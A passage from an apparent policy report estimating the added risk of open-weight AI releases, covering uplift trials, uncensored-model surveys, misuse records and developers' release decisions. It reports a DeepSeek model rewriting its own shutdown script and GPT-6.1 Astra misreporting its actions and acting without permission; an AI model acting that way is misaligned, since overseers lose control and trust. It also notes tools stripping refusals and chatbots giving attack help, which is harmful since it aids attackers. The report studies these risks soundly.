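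The method assumes that equal scores mean equal help. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a small test from September that gives this assumption a little support. A molecular biologist graded several models' research reports on a method for preparing patient samples. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85 per cent at their highest effort setting, and the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 75. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The test used only one judge and one question, which an expert had written. Two models with the same score might still differ in how well they read a novice's photograph or respond to a novice's vague question.

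It also assumes that the tools and the users are similar. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch among the best models of three companies and ask one to check another. A person with one open model on a home computer has less help. But since 2025 people have become more used to AI and have built better tools around the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, because specialised biology systems already make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

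The baseline is a more serious problem. Active Site compared models with the internet, and Anthropic measures uplift in its Mythos Preview card against the tools of 2023. Neither comparison isolates what one more open-weight release adds. A trial that did so would need a control group using the best existing open model, and it would have to be large. If 10 per cent of novices succeeded with the existing model and 14 per cent with the new one, researchers would need more than 800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the same approximation as before.

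Trials are therefore more useful for measuring how much a whole generation of models helps than for judging one release. An assessor can use a trial to measure the total uplift over using the internet alone, then compare benchmark scores to estimate how much of it the new model adds, although benchmarks predict practical help poorly. If later trials tested several generations of models in the same way, researchers could check how closely practical success follows benchmark scores.

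Developers also often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR published lessons from a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, which took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four leading models came out during the trial. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that each release gets. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can still reverse, so it excludes open-weight releases.

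A trial of closed models can still give early warning about open ones if the results arrive in time. Active Site's participants started work in late June 2025, and the paper came out nearly eight months later, in February 2026. That is longer than most recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The wait could be shorter next time, because much of the effort went into designing and piloting the tasks. According to METR, most of the costs are fixed, so the organisers could add an open-weight model to a planned trial for little extra money.

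### What forecasters made of the result

Someone still has to translate success in a harmless laboratory task into a risk of real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to try. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report their median predictions of who would complete the core tasks, made before the results came out:

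| Forecasters | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated both the novices and the models. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the groups were small. Experts' intuitions about what novices can do in a laboratory are therefore a doubtful basis for estimating q₀ and q₁, even when the experts know the work well.

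The institute also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, on purpose or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The original answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

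Next the forecasters considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the people with models completed the core tasks, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did (compared with 5 per cent of those using the internet alone), and 1.3 per cent if half did. Raising the success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because a real attacker must also obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the disease.

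They didn't expect anything like a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the model group was 7 per cent if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures came from advice that newer models no longer give, so the forecasts may now be too low.

The conditional forecasts can give a rough value for h. A rise in novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. Some of the increase may come from experts, because such a trial result would also suggest that models had become more useful to them. The increase also covers every model in use, so a single open-weight release would account for only a fraction of it, unless it was the first to give attackers that level of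 help.

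## Counting documented misuse

Uplift trials measure how much a model improves an attempt to do harm, but not how many people make serious attempts in a year (N in the formula for h) or how much harm each success causes (D). Estimates of both have to start from what people have already done with released models.

Arguments about open weights often confuse four counts:

- modified models in circulation, such as versions without refusals
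- applications built on those models
- recorded acts of misuse, in which someone used a model to defraud, hack or abuse a victim
- harm done, meaning what the victims lost

Only harm done is measured in the same units as h, and it has the least evidence. Models and applications are the easiest to count, because anyone can search a public website for them. But these counts don't measure harm, because a model may never be run and an application may have thousands of users or none.

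### Modified models in circulation

Two surveys have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how 17,104 models and their training datasets were derived from one another. They reasoned that a model trained on harmful material or copied from an uncensored model is probably uncensored, even if its description doesn't say so. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known not to be, and it labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

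For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched for models by keyword and by publisher, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. The company found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on home computers.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
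| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other uncensored models | 2,951 | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 mergers of several models) |
| Applications on GitHub | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications judged malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

Most of the models both surveys found were copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, and three accounts had made 52 per cent of them. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on other hosting sites as well. Deleting an original would leave all these copies in place, so the number of copies indicates how hard a model is to withdraw, but not how many people misuse it.

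The two surveys also define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues apply the term to any model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. Their most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads. It is an ordinary base model that Mistral AI trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so it had no refusals to remove. Six more of their ten most downloaded entries are ordinary releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI.

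This broad definition probably affects the number of models only modestly, because most of the candidates came from searches for words such as "uncensored". It affects the number of downloads much more. The reported average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, and the seven ordinary models account for about 40 per cent of that.

The definition works for counting the compliant models available to attackers, who don't care whether someone removed a model's refusals or it never had any. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed to run it on EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B, which was never trained to refuse requests. But a count of models that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards should exclude such models.

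Downloads are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. Software that fetches the same model repeatedly inflates the count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may add only one.

Both surveys have other weaknesses. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and found that these answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, so the label doesn't mean a model always complies. The 22 models with safeguards that they tested answered 23 per cent. 10a Labs didn't check its classifier against human judgement, so its totals could be too high or too low. It also counted repositories (pages that hold a model's files), and two repositories may contain the same weights.

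### Faster production, mostly of small models

In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs reports that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

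The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 55.5 per cent of new models in its first month and 54 per cent in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people were still making about 155 models a month by other methods, up from the earlier average of 89. That growth may have happened before the tool came out.

The rise in production also does not show that misuse rose. The number of new applications on GitHub grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but the climb began in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install. The people building applications apparently already had enough uncensored models.

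Much of that supply also lacks the capabilities measured by the tests that attract most attention. In the 10a Labs survey, 41 per cent of entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops. A test for frontier capability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or carrying out a complete attack on a network, would have found little in models of this size, so their developers could have published the weights unchanged. The share that frontier tests would not have affected is probably higher than 41 per cent, because the other entries cover all remaining sizes.

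Small models are also the ones people download most. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75 per cent of downloads, although automated requests inflate the figures, particularly for small models. A small model may be enough for erotic role-play or a simple scam message. A test for those uses would have to check different things, such as whether the training data contained sexual material involving children.

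### Applications built on uncensored models

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use an uncensored model, offer one as the default or recommend one. Its classifier labeled 411 of them explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It labeled the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve either lawful or harmful purposes.

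Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand. They judged only 14 malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling, and described most of the rest as harmless in purpose. If the same 6 per cent rate applied to the applications in the later survey, about 100 would be malicious instead of 411. The surveys cover different periods, so the share may have risen, but it is also difficult to judge which applications are malicious. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools, and a program that scans a network for weaknesses can help either an intruder or the network's owner.

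Most of these applications seem to have received little attention. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. A group of 109 applications that used one publisher's models had more than a third of those stars. Stars don't measure the number of users, but the figures suggest that a few projects matter far more than the rest.

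Websites give a better view of services that have customers. Lin and colleagues started with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these, 52 used at least one model on the survey's uncensored list. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and some of its prompts involved child sexual abuse. But sexual role-play between adults is legal in many countries, so a service counted as "malicious" isn't necessarily criminal.

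The uncensored model these websites used most often, in 18 of the 52 cases, dates from 2023 and has 13 billion parameters. Withholding a much stronger model in 2025 would have made little difference to the websites' operators, who already had one that met their needs. Most of the websites also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

Underground forums provide the closest link to crime in either survey. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models, or 0.2 per cent. Twenty promoted applications, and the other 12 explained how to build one. The count is a minimum, because the researchers searched for the names of known models and sellers can hide which model they use. An advertisement is evidence that someone hoped to sell a service, but it doesn't establish that a buyer used the service to harm anyone.

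### Recorded acts of misuse

The broadest study of recorded cases is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed 499 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and classed 198 as involving malicious use. Many of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Fraudsters impersonated company executives, for instance, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge.

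For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output, who suffered, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They didn't systematically record which model was involved or whether its weights were open, so their data can't be used to work out what share of the 198 cases involved an open model. They do report that wherever they knew which tool someone had used to make fake nude images, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, but they don't say how many cases that covers.

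The evidence on child sexual abuse imagery supports the same conclusion. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing such material with AI. Casper and colleagues report the same finding, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the internet. This ranking doesn't give the share of cases that involve open-weight models, but it is still the strongest link in these sources between open weights and a serious crime. It concerns image generators, which tests of a language model's knowledge of biology or hacking don't cover.

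The best-described case in cybercrime involved a closed model. State of AI recounts a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets. The model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' own security analyses, report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations.

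Interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, are a rare source of evidence on misuse that doesn't depend on AI companies. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted them in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The former members told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, she writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 people, who described using AI for weapons, tactics and security. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one former member recalled foreign trainers demonstrating AI to senior members with a projector.

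The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Most of the companies behind these chatbots publish the weights of at least some models, but anyone can use all six chatbots online, so the list doesn't show that anyone in the group ran a model privately. Extremists elsewhere use hosted services too, and DW reported that some were sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

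One reason may be that hosted services often help attackers, who then have less reason to take the trouble of running an open model. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the pilot study that the Combating Terrorism Center published, almost a third of models' responses to terrorist requests gave meaningful help despite the safeguards.

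People disagree about how much AI has changed terrorism. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, many of the expected threats are still hypothetical, and terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The interviews weaken the first claim but fit the second, since a chatbot on a phone is all three. They cannot show how often an attack succeeded only because of AI.

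Bengio and colleagues summarise test results and precautions for biology. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This evidence concerns the models' capabilities and doesn't include a count of attempts to misuse them.

| Kind of misuse | What the records contain | How often an open model is identified |
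|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Deepfake impersonations, scams and extortion | Unknown, because the incident study didn't record it |
| Cybercrime | Company disclosures and forum listings | The main disclosure involved a closed model, and 0.2% of forum listings involved uncensored ones |
| Sexual imagery | Many incidents and child-protection reports | In every fake-nude case with a known tool, and more often than any other tool for AI-made child abuse imagery |
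| Terrorism | Interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members | Unclear, because all six tools named are available as hosted chatbots and the interviews don't establish private use |
| Biology | Tests and precautions | No case of misuse to classify |

These findings support the cautious wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls open models common in "some forms of misuse", but they don't justify a single percentage for all misuse.

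### Why closed models appear more often in company reports

Anthropic could describe the Claude Code campaign in detail because the attackers used its own service. No company has comparable records of what people do with a model on their own computers. Reports from AI companies will therefore mostly describe misuse of hosted models, even if local misuse is just as common. The size of this detection bias can be calculated from an assumption about how much easier hosted misuse is to detect.

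Suppose that a share o of recorded cases involved a locally run open model, and that a hosted case is r times as likely to be recorded as a local one. The true share is then

true share = (o × r) / (o × r + 1 − o)

If 10 per cent of recorded cases involved local models, the true share would depend on r as follows:

| How much likelier a hosted case is to be recorded | True share of local cases |
|---|---|
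| Equally likely | 10% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 53% |
| 20 times | 69% |

The value of r is unknown and differs between crimes. A fake nude image or a fraudulent call reaches a victim, who may report it regardless of where the criminal ran the model. A stolen password or a plan for an attack may carry no sign that AI was involved. Even when investigators have the image or message, they may not be able to identify the tool that made it. Tse and colleagues point out that people can use open models to produce large amounts of synthetic material with no detectable signature.

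Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts, which can see that use and could in principle check it for abuse, as closed developers do. But a host may have little interest in checking. For example, 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it.

Anyone who relied only on company reports would conclude that closed models account for most misuse. Surveys of uncensored models have the opposite bias, because researchers can count models that people publish openly, but someone who persuades a hosted chatbot to help with a crime leaves nothing on a public website.

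Interviews, police investigations and reports from victims are more useful for comparing misuse of open-weight and hosted models because they don't depend on the developer's records. For example, investigators could examine the computers of a random sample of convicted fraudsters and record which models they had installed and which services they had used. Criminals who get caught may differ from those who don't, but the sample wouldn't favour hosted models just because companies monitor their use. Juelich's interviews, a small example of this approach, suggest that the prominence of hosted chatbots isn't entirely a result of how companies detect misuse, although 27 former members of one group can't represent attackers in general.

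### From recorded acts to harm

An incident count doesn't directly measure harm. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they classified the incident by the worst case they could imagine. That is reasonable for mapping the kinds of harm AI might cause, but some of the harms in their data may never have happened. They also warn that journalists may over-report sensational cases such as deepfakes, and that harm that builds up slowly rarely appears as an incident.

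Incident databases don't show how often misuse occurs, because they contain only the cases their contributors learned of. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and how serious it is.

Comparing two lists of incidents can show roughly how much both have missed. Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 50 appear on both. The second list contains a quarter of the cases on the first, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains about a quarter of all cases. That puts the total at about 600, twice the 300 that the lists contain together. In practice, lists that draw on the same news coverage overlap more than independent ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method also can't account for types of misuse that never appear on either list.

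For common crimes, it may be better to start from the total harm and narrow it down:

h = H × a × o × x

Here H is the yearly harm from the crime, a is the share of it in which criminals used AI, o is the share of that harm involving open models, and x is the share of that which would not have happened without the release. In an invented example, a type of fraud costs 10 billion dollars a year and the three shares are 5, 20 and 2 per cent, so the harm added by the release, h, is 2 million dollars a year. If each share could be too high or too low by a factor of three, h could be anywhere from about 74,000 to 54 million dollars.

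Crime statistics and victim surveys can supply H for many kinds of fraud. Documented misuse gives only a rough idea of a and o, and none of the records described here measures x. The share x depends on what attackers could have used instead, so it has to come from comparing models. An assessor without data on x should state a range for it and show how the answer changes across that range.

### What it means that no catastrophe has happened

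For catastrophes, there may be no cases to count. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. How reassuring this absence is depends on how long it has lasted and on the rate of catastrophe one wants to rule out.

If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

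P(no events) = e^(−λT)

If no events are recorded in T years, the upper limit on the yearly rate λ, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which the chance of recording none would be 5 per cent. This limit is 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T, which statisticians call the rule of three. After three years without a recorded event, the limit is therefore about one a year.

| Years without an event | Highest compatible rate per year |
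|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

A rate can be compatible with the record and still be unlikely. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, the chance of three years without one would be only 5 per cent. If they happened once a century, it would be 97 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by nearly 20 to 1. An empty record is therefore good evidence against frequent catastrophes, but it doesn't show which low rate is right.

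The rates that experts disagree about are low. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities. Three years without such an epidemic have a probability of 99.1 per cent at the lower rate and 95.6 per cent at the higher one, so they are little evidence for either rate over the other. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out the higher rate and 1,000 to rule out the lower, which is why estimates of the risk have to rely heavily on forecasts and uplift trials.

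The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays constant, but open models have become much more capable. If only models from the last six months could give serious help, only those six months count, and the upper limit rises from one event a year to six. Ten models available for three years provide three years of evidence, not thirty, because the same attackers can choose among all of them.

An assessor also has to know what to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the catastrophic risks from advanced AI are ones analysts haven't anticipated, so no one can assign them a probability. The rule of three can't put an upper limit on that probability either, because it works only for an event someone has defined, such as an epidemic above a certain size.

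Forecasts about how a catastrophe would happen are easier to test than forecasts of its probability. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offered nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. Neither a single attack nor decades without one would refute a forecast of 0.3 per cent a year, but one well-investigated attack could refute a hypothetical prediction about what kind of model the attackers would use.

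Such a prediction can't be checked until an attack happens, and investigators might never learn which model was involved, especially if the attackers ran it privately. Forecasters could get answers sooner by also predicting smaller events with a deadline, such as how many criminal convictions by the end of 2027 will involve a locally run model. Repeating these forecasts every year would show whose judgement about open-model misuse deserves more weight before anyone has to rely on it to assess the risk of a catastrophe.

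## Finding out what test results change

Evidence that a model is dangerous prevents harm only if the developer acts on it (c in the formula) and the action still works once the weights are public (m). Public records of past releases give some evidence about c, while estimates of m depend mostly on experiments with modified models.

### How to tell whether a test changed a release

An investigator can credit a test with changing a release only after learning what the developer planned beforehand, what the test found, what the developer then did, and what else could explain the change. The plan is often missing. Without a dated plan, outsiders can't tell whether a release was delayed for safety or followed its ordinary schedule.

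The best-documented recent case involves a closed model. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Internal tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI dropped the release, and its head of safety systems explained why in an interview. Other pressures may have contributed. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had less to lose by skipping this model because it expected later ones to be more capable. But the test results are the most likely main cause, because the faults were specific to this model. The case is still weak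 evidence about c for open weights, because the faults concerned how the model behaved towards its users, not how useful it was to attackers.

The history of gpt-oss is less clear. According to Transformer, OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety testing. The delay made time for a test and was not a response to a bad result. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept the weights private, testing made the model more available. The formula assumes that the developer would have released the model without testing it. For a more cautious developer, a test may be useful mainly because it allows a harmless release.

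The release of Kimi K3 comes close to a natural experiment, because Moonshot announced its schedule before the test results were published. It launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model's hacking ability. TechInformed reported that the agencies found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. According to Anzen Research, which audited the model, Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

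This doesn't prove that Moonshot ignored a warning. The same assessment found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, so the company could have read the results as reassuring. Moonshot also had a strong commercial reason to release the weights on schedule. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. A developer short of computing capacity therefore loses more by withholding weights than one with capacity to spare.

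Governments can also decide whether developers release weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. That conclusion assumes officials looked at the risk before each release, which their inaction alone doesn't show.

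Two other releases from 2026 did change. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, citing the cybersecurity risk. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had set out to build a better coding agent, but the model also turned out to be highly capable of discovering exploits. Z.AI's explanation and the early testing by security partners suggest that the results influenced the decision. But Moonshot left 11 days between the hosted launch of Kimi K3 and its deadline for releasing the weights, and did the same for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a gap of that length is routine among Chinese developers, the safety findings may account for only a few days of Z.AI's delay.

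Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a developer altering an open-weight model. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026) calls it unusual for a launch announcement to explain how a company measured a model's ability to write working exploits and then deliberately reduced it. Fear of AI-assisted hacking was already growing, so Moonshot may have decided on the reduction before it saw any scores. Maier also points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were available.

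OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios, and published smaller versions first. It released the full weights later that year.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

The table sets out what is known about the main open releases. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is included for comparison.

| Release | Relevant tests on record | What happened to the weights |
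|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Mostly refusal rates | No change known |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5 | None after tampering in the developers' reports | No change known |
| gpt-oss | Worst-case fine-tuning, with outside review | Delayed for testing, then published |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | US government tests after release | Already public |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Apparently none before release | No change known |
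| GLM-5.2 | Outside tests after release | Already public |
| Kimi K3 | British and American tests four days before the weights came out | Published on the planned date |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Company tests, four outside groups and a fine-tuning study | Published; the smaller model's weights followed testing |
| GLM-5.3 | Tests by Z.AI and security partners | Delayed two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's tests of exploit writing | Hacking ability reduced before the planned release |

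No developer in these cases permanently withheld weights it had planned to publish. The two releases with the clearest changes both came in the second half of 2026, and the changes concerned hacking. No biology result in the table led to a known change.

An empty entry can mean that a developer did no testing or that it did not describe any. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" in their survey of technical reports doesn't imply that a company did nothing. Of the ten language-model families they examined, six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned staged release or training the model to resist tampering. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* states only that DeepSeek does not appear to have run safety tests before releasing DeepSeek-V3.2.

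Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned considering safety when choosing training data, and none mentioned tests after tampering. These kinds of model have the best-documented link to serious crime, so the lack of published testing may matter more for them than for many language models.

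Several of the tests in the table came too late to affect the model they examined. NIST published CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking after people had been downloading it for a month, and The Next Web reported that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 after its weights were public. Such tests can influence only later releases. To detect that influence, an investigator would have to show that the developer changed its next model because of the test, which is difficult because models also change for many other reasons.

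DeepSeek's new release policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a test result changed a developer's decisions. On 3 December 2026 the company published rules for deciding which of its future models to release with open weights. A week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Although the timing suggests a connection, DeepSeek had probably begun the work before the report, since it is unlikely to have written a 12-page policy and set up an ethics committee in a week.

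The policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets them out:

- L1 models are weaker than the best existing open-weight model in the field concerned. DeepSeek can release them once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval from the ethics committee.
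- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release their weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's limits.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). This policy resembles the tiered approach that *Beyond the Binary* proposed in February 2026. It should make c easier to estimate, because DeepSeek has said in advance how it would respond to a bad result.

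The policy has two weaknesses. First, DeepSeek will test models without its hosted service's filters but with their trained refusals still in place, so the test won't show what a model could do after worst-case fine-tuning. Second, the first two tiers depend on the best open-weight model available at the time. As that model improves, DeepSeek can release more capable models as L1, and these increases can accumulate, as they can under any comparison with recent models. ChinaTechNews reports that the company will rely on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits.

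### Results that never become public

Most published tests are ones that the model passed. A company that finds a serious danger and quietly cancels a model's release has no release to document, and may not want to reveal that it built something dangerous. A company that finds a danger and publishes the weights anyway has an even stronger reason to keep the result private.

These two kinds of silence distort the record in opposite directions. Suppose that a is the chance that a change made because of a bad result becomes public, and b is the chance that a bad result the developer ignored becomes public. Among the known cases, the share in which the developer acted will be

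observed share = (c × a) / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

If developers in fact act on half of all bad results, the record could look very different depending on a and b:

| Chance that a change becomes public | Chance that an ignored result becomes public | Apparent value of c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% |

The second row describes companies that quietly abandon some models while outsiders expose the dangers of those they release. The third describes companies that advertise their caution and hide their failures to act. Open weights make the second row's pattern more likely than closed weights do, because anyone can test a released model and find a danger the developer ignored. But such a test can't show whether the developer knew about the danger.

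Some developers do announce pauses or delays in training. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) notes that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Both companies mainly sell access to closed models, and a reputation for caution may help them with customers and regulators. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

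The public record can't narrow c much even without this bias. If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro count as releases that changed because of a worrying result, and Kimi K3 as one that did not, developers acted in two of three cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate of 9 to 99 per cent. The cases also come from only two companies, and someone could reasonably classify any of the three differently.

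Developers could improve the evidence by registering their plans, as medical researchers register trials. Before testing began, a developer would give an outside body the model's name, the planned release date, the tests, the score that would cause concern and the planned response to such a score. The outside body could later publish how many registered models came out unchanged, came out late or altered, or never came out. DeepSeek has promised to include a statement on risks in its future model cards, but this would help less because a model that the company holds back may never have a card.

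### Filtering the training data

When a developer does act, the effect depends on how hard the change is to reverse. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has the best experimental support. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the filter's effect by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different training data.

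The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document flagged in the first, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training. It therefore also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

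The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

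The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the other defences. A business that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore less likely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

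The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour per chip. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap attack recovers little, but an attacker with a seven-figure budget could collect far more text and train for much longer.

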